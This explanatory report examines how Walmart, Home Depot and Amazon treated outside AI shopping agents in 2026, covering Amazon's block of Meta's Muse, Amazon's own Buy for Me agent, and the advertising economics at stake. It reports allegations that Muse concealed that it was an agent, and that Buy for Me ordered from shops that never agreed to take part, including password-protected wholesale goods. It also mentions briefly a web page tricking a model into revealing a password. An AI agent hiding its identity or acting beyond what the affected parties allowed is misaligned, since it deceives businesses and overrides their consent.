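Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared shopping format, that day. It listed Home Depot among the companies endorsing the protocol, but not among the retailers that helped develop it. An endorsement is a fairly weak commitment, and it is not clear whether Home Depot takes orders through the protocol.

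If it does, the protocol could handle part of Brown's condition, because it gives customers a standard way to link their shop accounts to an agent. But it wouldn't cover every agent. eCommerceNews' *AI shopping agents reshape retail buying & checkout* (2026) noted that OpenAI has its own Agentic Commerce Protocol, so a retailer that wants to work with several AI companies may need to support more than one format.

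### How the condition compares with Walmart's

Walmart and Home Depot both want to know which agent is visiting and for whom. Only Walmart has announced a dedicated machine interface for outside agents in general, and only Walmart lets customers set a spending limit that the store enforces. If a contractor told Muse to spend no more than $600 at Home Depot, Muse would have to enforce the limit itself. Home Depot has not announced an equivalent of Walmart's Agent Profile, which would let the store block a $640 order.

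Home Depot's condition is in one way more generous than Walmart's invitation-only gateway, because any agent could in principle pass the test Brown described. A three-person start-up can publish a key and sign its agent's requests just as Meta can. But this won't help the start-up much until Home Depot says what kind of identification it accepts, and Home Depot could still decide to accept only makers it knows.

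Neither Home Depot nor Meta appears to have announced a result from their talks by early December. Meta already lets Muse identify itself to Walmart, where Muse shops under its own profile. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Meta was also negotiating with Amazon, and that how Muse would connect was one of the open issues. Much of the engineering would carry over between retailers, because any of them could check Muse's signatures against the same published key.

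So cost is probably not the main obstacle for Meta. Walmart offered Muse a faster route, help from Sparky and Black Friday deals in exchange for following its terms. Home Depot has publicly offered only access to its site. If Muse can already buy drywall on HomeDepot.com without being declared, Meta gains little by declaring it. That would change if Home Depot started to block undeclared agents or gave declared ones something they can't get otherwise, such as a contractor's negotiated prices.

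## Amazon shuts out other companies' agents

Amazon and Home Depot both want AI agents to identify themselves, but only Home Depot has said it will admit those that do. Amazon has blocked Muse since September 2026, and in early December no outside agent appeared to have permission to shop in its store.

### Amazon's case for refusing

Amazon's main argument, made in a statement to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, was that an app offering to shop for people at another company's store should "operate openly" and accept that company's decision on whether to take part. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that Amazon called this "fairly straightforward".

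Amazon worries about being blamed for orders that Muse places, much as a restaurant can refuse to appear in a delivery app because it doesn't want the blame for cold food. If Muse buys nappies in the wrong size, the customer will return them to Amazon and complain to its staff, although Amazon had no part in the choice. A shop that has to handle an agent's mistakes has a fair claim to decide whether to do business with it.

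Amazon also got no advance notice that Muse would enter its store and never authorised it, the company told Retail Dive (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*). A few weeks' warning would have given Amazon time to prepare, for example by testing how Muse handles a page that offers both a subscription and a one-off purchase, or by telling customer service staff what to do when someone disputes an agent's order.

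Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, listed security, privacy and transparency as Amazon's stated concerns. The privacy concern is the most specific. Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asks it to. Amazon believes this "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", according to GeekWire, as quoted by Deutscher. A customer making a simple purchase may not have thought about how much those pages reveal.

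Amazon's remaining argument, which it had already made in 2025 in its dispute with Perplexity, is that replacing human shoppers with agents would make the shopping experience worse. This is the weakest part of its case, because customers can judge the experience themselves and stop using an agent that shops badly. The argument is stronger when applied to Amazon's costs, since customers often return badly chosen products.

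Amazon's argument that outside agents need permission is less persuasive because Amazon doesn't always wait for permission itself. Its Buy for Me feature sends its own agent to other retailers' sites, and James said the company has used the opt-out approach before.

### Twelve days in September

Meta announced Muse on 8 September, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times within five days. Sometime in the next week or so, Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse entirely, and Meta refused. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) mentions "requests", so Amazon probably asked more than once.

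Amazon then blocked Muse late on Sunday 20 September. Bishop reported it at 11:05 that night Seattle time, when it was already Monday in New York. This is probably why some reports date the block to the 21st.

Anyone who sent Muse to Amazon after that got a pop-up notice. According to Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, the notice said that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" violated Amazon's terms of use and that customers had agreed to those terms. Customers could still shop at Amazon themselves.

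Amazon addressed the notice to the customer because its Conditions of Use are a contract with the customer, and Meta may never have agreed to them. Reports of the episode describe a notice and a block but no penalties for customers, though a Muse user who reads the notice might reasonably worry about losing their Amazon account.

Kitson expected the block to have little effect on Amazon's total sales, because people mostly use agents to research products and then decide for themselves. A month later, Zuckerberg said that shopping was Muse's most common use, that more than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and that the average purchase was over $200 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). If the share of users who shopped applied to all of Muse's more than 10 million accounts, at least 2.5 million people had shopped with it. That is many for a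 six-week-old app but few compared with Amazon's customers, and it isn't clear how many of them bought anything.

### Passwords and purchase histories

Meta's main defence is that Muse can't see a customer's passwords or payment details, but Amazon says Muse captures its customers' credentials. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) concluded that Amazon's account partly contradicts Meta's.

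The two accounts may be compatible, because "Muse" can mean either the AI model or Meta's whole service. The customer gives the service an Amazon password, and Amazon can fairly object to Meta, an outside company, holding it. Keeping the password from the model should prevent a malicious web page from tricking the model into revealing it.

Hiding the password doesn't limit what Muse can read after it signs in, so Meta's assurance doesn't address Amazon's complaint about purchase histories.

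At the time of the block, Meta could in theory read the data on each customer's virtual machine, according to Deutscher. Meta was testing a new version with a limited number of users, the Muse Confidential VM, which is meant to make such access impossible, and planned to release it by the end of 2026. If it works as described, customers will have less reason to worry about Meta's staff reading their Amazon orders, although Muse itself would still read them.

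### Did Muse disclose that it was an agent?

Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in each request it sends, and Amazon says Muse didn't do this. There is little independent evidence, but it supports Amazon's claim. In Loosemore's trial with the rubbish-collection site, Muse didn't identify itself either.

Loosemore also cited others who had looked more closely and suggested that Muse deliberately hides what it is. That accusation is more serious because hiding takes deliberate work. An agent that uses an ordinary browser may fail to declare itself simply because nobody at the company added a declaration. Loosemore couldn't check the accusation because Muse wasn't available in Britain.

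Muse probably did not disclose that it was an agent when it visited Amazon in September. Meta's replies to Amazon, as the press reported them, were mostly about security and do not seem to dispute this. It is much less certain that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits anyway, since it showed those users a notice. It hasn't explained how, but it probably helped that Muse runs in Meta's data centres. Nobody outside the two companies can say how many visits Amazon missed, because customers whose orders went through would have had no reason to report it.

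Amazon probably wouldn't have let Muse in even if Muse had identified itself. An agent that gives its name should be admitted at Home Depot, but at Amazon the name would mainly have made Muse easier to block, and Meta had already refused to keep Muse away voluntarily. Amazon's complaint about secrecy is fair, but its policy gives agents' makers little reason to be open.

### The clause that Amazon relies on

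Amazon's Conditions of Use prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) quoted this clause after Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that its agent stop buying on Amazon.

The wording fits a scraper much better than a shopping agent. A program that copies a million prices for a competitor is clearly gathering and extracting data. Muse also reads prices, but only to buy something like a pack of paper towels for a customer who could have read the same prices without it. Amazon can reply that the clause covers "robots", and that software browsing a shop without a person is a robot in any ordinary sense. A defender of Muse could answer that the word "similar" limits the clause to robots that collect data.

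The requirement that agents identify themselves gives Amazon a simpler argument, if Muse really didn't comply. But the requirement is odd alongside a ban on robots, since there is little point in telling agents how to identify themselves if they are all forbidden. Most likely, Amazon forbids agents unless it has approved them, which would also explain why its notice called Muse "unauthorised".

A contract term might not be enough to override a customer's permission, and Amazon and Perplexity are fighting in court partly over this question. In August 2026, Amazon lost its court-ordered ban on Perplexity's shopping tool, but Deutscher noted that the ruling didn't stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms.

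### Google's and OpenAI's software

Amazon began shutting out AI companies' software long before Muse, mostly with a file called robots.txt. Many websites publish this file, which lists automated visitors by name and the pages each should stay away from. A program that respects the file downloads it first, looks for its own name and follows the instructions. The file doesn't stop a program whose maker ignores it.

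Amazon first restricted software that collects training data, then gradually extended its restrictions to software that helps people shop. Four reports cover the main steps: PPC Land's *amazon blocks ai bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools*, Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) and a later article by Modern Retail (2025).

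| Date | Software that Amazon barred | What the software does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI's GPTBot | Collects web pages for training AI models | PPC Land |
| July 2025 | New AI agents from Google | Help people shop | PYMNTS, citing The Information |
| August 2025 | Six more programs, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral | Collect web pages for AI companies | Modern Retail |
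| November 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT-User | Fetches current information when someone asks ChatGPT a question | Modern Retail |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot | Supports OpenAI's search engine | Modern Retail |

Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the August 2025 change, wrote that Amazon was "desperately trying to stop AI companies from training models on its data", but thought it was too late because the data was already in the models.

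Training can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-User mainly fetches pages to answer individual users' questions. If someone asks ChatGPT for a laptop under $1,000, the program can check shops' current prices. Without access to Amazon's pages, ChatGPT has to rely on other shops or second-hand information about Amazon. OpenAI's researchers estimated that its software handled around 50 million shopping questions a day, according to Modern Retail, so Amazon gave up the chance to have its pages used in many answers. Walmart and eBay had made no such changes when Modern Retail checked their files in 2025.

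Amazon's exclusion of ChatGPT-User is also evidence about its motives. The program goes by a published name, and a line in robots.txt works only on software that looks for its name and obeys. OpenAI had therefore met Amazon's demand for openness, at least with this program, and Amazon shut it out anyway. Amazon's principle allows this, because it also says that a business may refuse to take part. But the exclusion suggests that Muse's failure to identify itself was not the main reason Amazon blocked Muse. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* offered a commercial explanation, that Amazon was containing a threat to its dominance of online retail.

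The robots.txt entries mostly cover reading pages. An agent that shops through a browser may never check the file, so Amazon needs other methods to keep such agents out. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that Amazon was working to block Muse as well as agents from Google and OpenAI.

Some customers have since had trouble shopping at Amazon with OpenAI's Dots or an agent from the start-up Instinct, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. Amazon may be blocking both agents, or they may have gotten stuck, as browser agents often do. Amazon says it treats all outside agents alike.

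### Outside AI for sellers

On 23 September, three days after it blocked Muse, Amazon announced a plugin for businesses that sell in its store. The plugin lets them bring their Amazon data into outside AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, where it is still in beta. Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, presented it as a convenience for sellers who already use such tools.

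A seller of paper towels, for example, could ask Claude which packs are about to run out. Claude can't shop for anyone this way, so the ban on shopping agents still holds. But it shows that Amazon will work with an outside AI company when Amazon builds the connection and decides what information passes through it. Walmart's Agent Gateway gives Walmart the same kind of control over shopping, and Amazon could presumably build something similar for shoppers.

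### Amazon starts to talk about terms

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on 29 October that few customers were shopping through outside agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". The comparison is slightly unfair in Amazon's case, because blocking agents makes them inconvenient to use there.

But Jassy also said that Amazon expected to work with "horizontal agents", general assistants such as Muse that can shop at many stores. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that Jassy expected Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to remain the main agent that customers use there. A week earlier, when Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy had already welcomed Muse, Zuckerberg had sounded relaxed about the holdouts. "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early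 adopter," he said, and he offered to work with other companies on terms that made sense for them.

Jassy went further on 17 November, telling a conference held by the news company Semafor that Amazon had never ruled out admitting outside agents and was talking to each of the companies involved. For Amazon to admit them, agents must give customers a good experience, which he said they didn't yet do, and there must be a "fair exchange of value". Jassy also said that each retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with agents, according to IT Home.

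The "fair exchange of value" condition is a change from September, when Amazon's public case was about openness, security and privacy. Better security at Meta wouldn't satisfy it. The condition suggests that Amazon wants something in return for access, such as money, data or control over how Muse presents its products. Jassy does not seem to have said which.

Herrera gave the clearest account of the negotiations on 25 November, reporting that Amazon and Meta had met several times and that the two main issues were search results and advertising. Amazon's executives worried about losing advertising income, the quality of the results that Muse would show, and a weaker relationship with customers. Both chief executives would probably have to approve any deal. This account relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and both companies declined to comment.

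Search and advertising are hard to separate. Someone who looks for paper towels on Amazon sees packs that brands have paid to promote mixed in with the rest. If Amazon sends Muse a list instead, the companies have to agree whether the list includes the promoted packs and whether Muse must label them. They also have to decide whether Muse may reorder the packs, say by price per sheet, or show a cheaper pack from Walmart beside them. Giving Muse more freedom makes it more useful to the customer but gives brands less reason to pay Amazon for a good position.

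Amazon could require Muse to go through Alexa for Shopping, as it goes through Sparky at Walmart, which would leave Amazon largely in control of the ranking. Jassy's own example of agent shopping suggests this approach. He described a customer telling an app to buy the usual deodorant, which the app can do because it already has the customer's past orders, address and payment details. A retailer's own assistant has this information, but Muse has to get it from the customer or the retailer.

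Neither company appears to have announced an agreement by early December. Muse's users could therefore send it to find Black Friday deals at Walmart, but not at Amazon. Amazon has said that it applies its policies equally to all outside agents, so if the two companies do agree, other agent makers, such as OpenAI and Instinct, could reasonably ask for the same deal.

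## Amazon's own agents buy from other retailers' sites

Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, was already shopping at other companies' online stores when Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026. It lets customers stay in Amazon's app while ordering products that Amazon doesn't sell. Some shop owners who received these orders say they never agreed to take part, and critics accuse Amazon of using its agent on small shops' sites while forbidding other companies' agents to shop on its own.

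### How Buy for Me works

Buy for Me is part of Shop Direct, a larger programme that adds other shops' products to Amazon's search results. For example, a notebook from a small stationery company that sells only through its own website can appear in those results only if Amazon has already made a listing for it.

In *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, Morton quotes Amazon telling merchants that it creates listings from public information on their websites and refreshes them regularly. The listings should keep the merchant's prices and pictures, but Amazon may change titles and descriptions. Since March 2026, merchants have also been able to send Amazon their catalogues through companies that distribute product data.

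The purchase then goes as follows, according to what Amazon published at the launch in April 2025 and Amazon repeated with small changes in March 2026:

1. The customer sees the notebook in the search results, with a label showing that it comes from another store.
2. A "Shop Direct" button takes the customer to the shop's own website, after a notice that they are leaving Amazon. Some products also have a "Buy for Me" button.
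3. A customer who taps "Buy for Me" gets an Amazon checkout page and confirms the delivery address, tax, shipping fee and payment method.
4. Amazon's agent goes to the shop's website and completes the checkout there with the customer's name, address and card details.
5. The shop confirms the order and ships the notebook. The customer can track it under a separate tab in Amazon's app.

The shop also handles returns, exchanges and customer service. Amazon says it encrypts the customer's details, which protects them in transit, but the shop still receives a readable name and address so it can ship the order. According to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores*, Amazon creates a new email address for each order and forwards messages in both directions, so the shop doesn't get the customer's own email address.

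The agent runs on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also makes Duet, an outside agent that Amazon's rules would presumably bar from its store.

The total on Amazon's checkout page is an estimate of the price, shipping and tax, according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s new ‘Buy for me’ feature is a wild AI innovation*. Customers agree to pay up to $10 more than the estimate, according to an Amazon help page quoted in an article copied at izzareh.pages.dev. If the estimate for the notebook and its delivery is $25, the agent could spend $35, or 40% more. The article also reported that customers could buy only one item at a time, couldn't use promotional codes and weren't covered by Amazon's return policy. These terms applied to the early test, and Amazon may have changed them since.

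### From a small test to the main search bar

Amazon introduced Shop Direct in February 2025, according to Modern Retail (2026). At first it only linked to other shops' websites, and Amazon offered it to some American users of its app. Amazon also began testing Buy for Me in April. By November, Buy for Me covered more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000, GeekWire reported.

In March 2026, by Amazon's count, Shop Direct included over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, and customers could buy tens of millions of them through Buy for Me. The number of products available through Buy for Me had grown at least twentyfold in four months. By then, both features were open to all of Amazon's US customers.

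Two months later, they became part of Alexa for Shopping, the AI assistant that Amazon launched on 13 May. It replaced Rufus, an earlier assistant that customers had to open by clicking an icon. Alexa for Shopping answers in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). A customer can ask the assistant for the notebook, find it through Shop Direct and have Buy for Me place the order.

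Within Amazon's own store, the assistant can also add items to the cart on a schedule or when a price drops. Amazon's examples are adding healthy children's snacks every month and adding a sunscreen when its price falls to $10. The customer then checks out. Another feature buys an item automatically at a price the customer has set. Amazon's customers can therefore already hand much of their shopping to Amazon's own agent.

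The latest figures date from early November 2026. Amazon said that tens of millions of customers had discovered hundreds of millions of products from other shops, according to *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026), which noted that nobody outside Amazon could check this. Amazon doesn't seem to have published how many purchases the agent has made, which would better measure its importance.

At that point, Shop Direct was still available only to US customers. A week later, MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) reported that Canadians were getting AI help from Amazon to fill carts, buy essentials and track prices. It is not clear whether they can also use Buy for Me.

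### Shops that never signed up

Angie Chua founded Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, California, in 2016 and had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed odd orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Many were for discontinued or out-of-stock products, so she had to cancel several and refund the customers. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) also described a listing that showed trousers, which she has never sold, for one of her vinyl stickers.

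Amazon says it checks that each item is in stock and correctly priced, and that it doesn't generate AI images of a brand's products. The orders for discontinued products still went through, which is odd because the agent uses the shop's own checkout. Chua's shop software may still have accepted orders for products she had removed from her pages, but neither side appears to have explained this publicly.

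Chua posted a video about it on 28 December, and other owners searched Amazon for their own brands. Amanda Stewart of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing company in Salt Lake City, found all 4,000 of its products there. She had received about 16 orders through Buy for Me since November and had shipped some without knowing where they came from. Emi Moon, who sells digital art as Peachie Kei, found that Amazon had listed even her gift cards. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery supplier in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball that it doesn't sell, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

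Two sellers who got orders this way still reported problems. Sarah Burzio, a stationery seller quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), didn't worry at first because "we were getting customers", but then the customers began to complain. Brayan Montes-Tarazas, whose Denver company YamzWorld sells art, told WRTV in *Small business owners say Amazon is selling their products without permission* that he got the sale and the money. He objected that these buyers never saw his website or had a chance to join his mailing list. That contact may be worth more to a small brand than the first order, because it can bring the customer back.

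Stewart's problem was with a supplier. Mochi Kids also sells other brands' products, and one of those brands forbids its partners to sell on Amazon. When the brand found its products there, Stewart had to assure it that she hadn't listed them. An agent can't detect a contract like this from a product page, but Amazon could have found out about it by asking.

The most serious case involves Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York who sells paper goods to shops through a password-protected part of her website. Shops must show a certificate to buy there without paying sales tax. Gorin found that she could buy one of these wholesale products through Buy for Me as an ordinary customer. Such orders could leave her owing tax and reveal her wholesale prices to the public. This seems to contradict Amazon's statement that it uses public information, unless Gorin's shop software exposed the wholesale data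 outside the password-protected area.

Some anonymous merchants reported problems after the sale. One, whom Morton quotes from Reddit, had eight orders in a month, and half the customers phoned to ask for tracking because the shop's shipping emails apparently hadn't reached them. Another said customers had disputed 28% of the charges with their banks, which probably means three or four disputes, since that merchant had received only about a dozen orders. Customers who thought they were buying from Amazon may not have recognised the shop's name on their card statement.

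None of these accounts shows how common the problems are. Chua's survey collected 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, but she was looking for such brands. Amazon says it has received positive feedback but has not published figures. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program* described merchants as positive about Shop Direct and mixed about Buy for Me. That difference makes sense because Shop Direct sends customers to the shop's own website.

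### The opt-out and what Amazon changed

A shop could leave both programmes by emailing Amazon, which promised to remove it "promptly". According to EcommerceBytes, a shop apparently can't leave only one, so a shop that likes the links to its website but doesn't want the agent's orders has to give up both. Owners also have to discover that their shop is listed before they can ask to leave. Stewart had been receiving orders since November but learned of the programme only from Chua's video.

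The opt-out worked for Chua, but not completely. After Amazon told her the listings were gone, she still found incomplete ones with jumbled titles and keywords from her originals. She worried they would draw searches away from her own site.

Amazon has since given shops a way to join deliberately. On 11 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), it began accepting product data through companies such as Feedonomics and Salsify. This should prevent some of the mistakes in Chua's case, because prices and stock levels update in real time. In early November Amazon added a free portal where merchants can confirm that they own a website, submit their products and see which ones customers can find. Merchants can leave at any time, Schock reported.

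Amazon said it made the March change in response to positive feedback and requests to take part. It may also have been responding to the complaints, which the national press had covered two months earlier, but Amazon did not say so.

The merchants wanted Amazon to ask before listing them, but Amazon does not appear to have announced that change. It gave the figure of 400,000 merchants on the day it opened the data feeds, so few of them can have joined through the feeds. Its page for merchants still explained how to opt out.

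Merchants pay no fee to join, but Thompson (2026), in *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping*, says the terms give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use, copy and adapt their catalogue data. A shop that signs up to correct its prices may therefore agree to much more than having its products listed.

### Does Amazon follow its own rules?

Merchants accused Amazon of hypocrisy, and IBTimes UK used the charge in the title of its article, *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who had tracked Amazon's robots.txt file, called the approach "very unlike Amazon", which normally has brands apply, receive an invitation or set up their own listings.

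On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). He complained that Perplexity had sent agents into the store without telling Amazon or reaching an agreement first. He demanded that the agents identify themselves and respect Amazon's decisions, and he accused Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk. Amazon made much the same complaints about Muse, so it is fair to judge Buy for Me by the same standards.

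| Amazon's concern | Muse at Amazon | Buy for Me at small shops | Is the difference real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | None, according to Amazon | None, according to the merchants | No |
| Consent | Amazon never gave it | Amazon listed shops that had not agreed | No |
| Disclosure to the shop | Muse probably did not identify itself | The email address on each order names Buy for Me | Yes, for orders |
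| Customers' data | Muse signs in to the customer's account and can read past orders | Amazon says it can't see the customer's other orders from the shop | Yes |
| A way to refuse | Meta declined to remove Amazon | Amazon removes shops that ask | Yes, if the shop knows |

Amazon has no good defence for failing to notify individual merchants. Abby Glassenberg, president of the Craft Industry Alliance, told WRTV that Etsy and Shopify announced their deals with OpenAI in big press releases, so merchants knew about the deals whether or not they liked them. Amazon did announce Buy for Me publicly, but a stationery shop couldn't tell from a general announcement that its own catalogue was for sale on Amazon. Amazon itself complained that it had no warning about Muse, which Meta had also announced publicly.

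Amazon's claim at the launch that brands "have the choice if they want to participate" is also weak, because the merchants who complained got that choice only after Amazon had listed them.

Buy for Me goes further than Muse in one respect, because Amazon collects other shops' product information in advance and displays it beside its own goods. Muse visits a shop when a customer asks it to, and doesn't publish a catalogue of the shop's products. The ban on "data gathering and extraction tools" in Amazon's Conditions of Use would fit Buy for Me better than it fits Muse.

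Disclosure is a difference in Amazon's favour. Chua complained in her video that she couldn't tell which orders came from Amazon, but she and others identified them by the email address, and one merchant used it to block them automatically. The reports don't show whether Amazon's agent identifies itself while browsing, as Amazon requires of others. If it doesn't, a shop learns about the agent only when the order arrives.

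As Amazon describes it, its agent only needs to fill in a checkout form, whereas Muse holds the customer's Amazon password. The shops have less protection, since Amazon learns what its customers buy from them. Amazon says it prohibits the use of this information for decisions about its own products, stock and prices. That promise, which EcommerceBytes quotes in full, doesn't mention advertising.

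Amazon replied to the merchants that the programmes were tests, that they help small businesses reach new customers and that anyone could opt out. WRTV noted that in its reply Amazon did not acknowledge the lack of notice. Amazon doesn't seem to have publicly defended itself in detail against the charge of inconsistency.

Amazon could reasonably defend Buy for Me using its own public principle, under which agents should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". Amazon has never said there that an agent must get permission first. Buy for Me puts its name on its orders and Amazon removes shops that object, whereas Meta let Muse keep shopping at Amazon after being asked to stop. Amazon is mostly consistent by that standard, but this defence conflicts with its letter to Perplexity, in which it treats the failure to ask beforehand as part of the offence.

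The defence also depends on the shop's ability to notice and object. Amazon detected Muse and blocked it within two weeks of its launch, and it has lawyers to write to Meta. Stewart needed a stranger's video to notice. Amazon's public statement compares shopping agents to food delivery apps that serve restaurants. A complaint published by Artisans.coop makes a similar comparison to criticize Amazon, likening Buy for Me to DoorDash's listing of small restaurants. Its writer objected to having to opt out at all.

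### Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon's agent

Neither Walmart nor Home Depot appears to have commented publicly on Buy for Me, including on whether it blocks or accepts the agent. The merchants who complained by name were all small businesses, and many of them used Shopify. Shopify has added a default policy on robots and agents to its merchants' sites to discourage unauthorised scraping. It is unclear whether Shop Direct lists anything from Walmart or Home Depot.

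Walmart's and Home Depot's rules for outside agents would apply to Amazon's agents as well as Meta's. Amazon would need an invitation to Walmart's Agent Gateway and would have to accept a competitor's terms. At Home Depot, Buy for Me might already come close to meeting Brown's condition, since its orders include the customer's name and an email address that identifies the agent. If either company refused Amazon's agents, Amazon could hardly object, because its own principle lets a business refuse.

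## What each retailer stands to gain or lose in money

A retailer may earn less from an outside agent's order than from the same order placed by a person, who would have seen advertisements and might have bought something extra. But the agent may also bring an order that the retailer would otherwise have missed. Whether a retailer gains by admitting agents depends mainly on how often each of these happens and how much it earns from advertising. Amazon has far more to lose than Walmart because it earns about twelve times as much from advertising.

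### What changes when software does the browsing

Retailers earn advertising revenue from brands and sellers that pay to have their products shown prominently in search results and on other pages. When Muse shops through a browser, it receives the same sponsored results as a person, but a brand has little reason to pay for a good position when a program compares every pack on price and delivery date. If Muse opens sponsored listings while comparing, the brand may pay for clicks that no person made, and will presumably bid less for later clicks.

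Retailers also lose unplanned purchases. A person shopping for paper towels may also buy batteries and chocolates, whereas an agent usually buys only what the customer asked for. The retailer can send suggestions with its search results, but the agent may not pass them on.

Agents also make it easier to compare prices. Few people check five shops to save a dollar on paper towels, but an agent can do it with almost no effort from the customer. This hurts retailers whose customers don't usually look elsewhere. It may help Walmart, which competes on price and has been promoting its low prices heavily, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time*, an AP news report.

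The loss of customer data partly overlaps with the loss of advertising. A retailer that sees a customer reject two scented packs can show unscented products next time and charge brands for reaching that customer. If the customer tells only Muse the reasons for rejecting the packs, the retailer has less to sell to brands.

In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026), 86% of merchants expected agents to divert traffic from their websites. However, a merchant can still make a sale when the shopper doesn't visit its site.

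The main gain is orders that would have gone elsewhere. Someone who always buys paper towels at the supermarket might ask Muse for the cheapest pack and end up buying it from Walmart. Home Depot could also sell more of the items its stores don't carry. A typical store stocks 30,000 to 40,000 items, and the company sells many more online, according to its annual filing, *Form 10-K* (2026). A contractor who can't find an unusual pipe fitting on the shelf may give up, but an agent could search the whole catalogue.

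### How much each company earns from advertising

Walmart sold $150.4 billion of goods online in the year to January 2026 and took in nearly $6.4 billion from advertising, according to Walmart's *2026 CEO letter to shareholders* (2026). Its total revenue for the latest quarter was $188.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart reports $188.8 billion revenue in third quarter* (2026).

Amazon's sales between July and September were $112.9 billion in North America and $43.1 billion in the rest of the world (Amazon, 2026). These figures cover everything except cloud computing, including online shopping, physical shops, subscriptions and advertising. Rijo (2026) added up Amazon's advertising revenue for the last four quarters in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*. Toneguzzi (2026) reports Home Depot's sales in *Home Depot reports 4.9% sales growth in third quarter*.

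| | Walmart | Home Depot | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales, latest quarter | $188.8 billion | $43.4 billion | $201.9 billion |
| Online sales | $150.4 billion in the year to January 2026 | Does not appear to publish a quarterly dollar figure | $156.0 billion in the latest quarter for everything except cloud computing |
| Advertising income | Nearly $6.4 billion in the year to January 2026 | Does not appear to publish it | $78.0 billion in the year to September 2026 |
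| Source | EconoTimes; Walmart | Toneguzzi | Amazon; Rijo |

Amazon took in $19.6 billion from advertising in the latest quarter, or about $12.60 for every $100 of sales outside cloud computing. Walmart's advertising revenue is about $4.30 for every $100 of online sales. The comparison is rough because Amazon counts only its fees as sales when an outside company sells through it, which makes its advertising look larger in proportion.

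Both companies' totals also include advertising that has nothing to do with shopping agents. Amazon doesn't separate the sponsored products in its store from the commercials on Prime Video. Walmart's total includes Vizio, the television maker it owns. PPC Land's *Walmart Connect hits 41% growth as ad business nears $6.4B* explains that Walmart's total isn't a single revenue line, because the company records some advertising as a reduction in its costs.

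Even so, Amazon's retail business relies heavily on advertising. Outside cloud computing, Amazon made an operating profit of $10.3 billion in the latest quarter, and its advertising revenue was almost twice that. Amazon doesn't publish what the advertising costs to run, but unless it costs nearly half of what it brings in, the rest of the retail business lost money.

Walmart also has an advertising business to protect. Its finance chief, John David Rainey, told investors in February that "fully a third of our profit" in the latest quarter was related to advertising and membership fees, as reported in AdExchanger's *Walmart's Ad Revenue Totaled $6.4 Billion In 2025*. Advertising grew 37% worldwide in that quarter, according to Walmart (2026). This is the same kind of business that agents threaten at Amazon, though Walmart's is still much smaller.

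Amazon's advertising growth fell to 11% in the latest quarter, from 26% in the previous one (the second figure leaves out currency effects). Amazon attributed the slowdown mainly to its Prime Day sale, which moved from July to June in most large countries. Combining the two quarters removes most of that effect and gives growth of about 18%. Amazon expects advertising growth "in the high teens" for the last three months of 2026, so it doesn't seem to expect agents to hurt its advertising much this year.

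### A simple model of when admitting agents pays

The following model is an illustration, with invented amounts. Take a retailer deciding whether to admit an agent, and let:

- m be its profit on an order before advertising
- a be the advertising income it loses when an agent buys instead of a person
- f be the fee it pays to the agent's maker
- s be the share of the agent's orders that are new sales, meaning that the retailer would not have had them otherwise

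The retailer earns m − f on each new sale. On the other orders it also earns m − f, but a person would have placed those orders anyway and brought in m + a. The retailer is therefore worse off by a + f on each of them. The average effect of an agent's order on profit is:

s(m − f) − (1 − s)(a + f)

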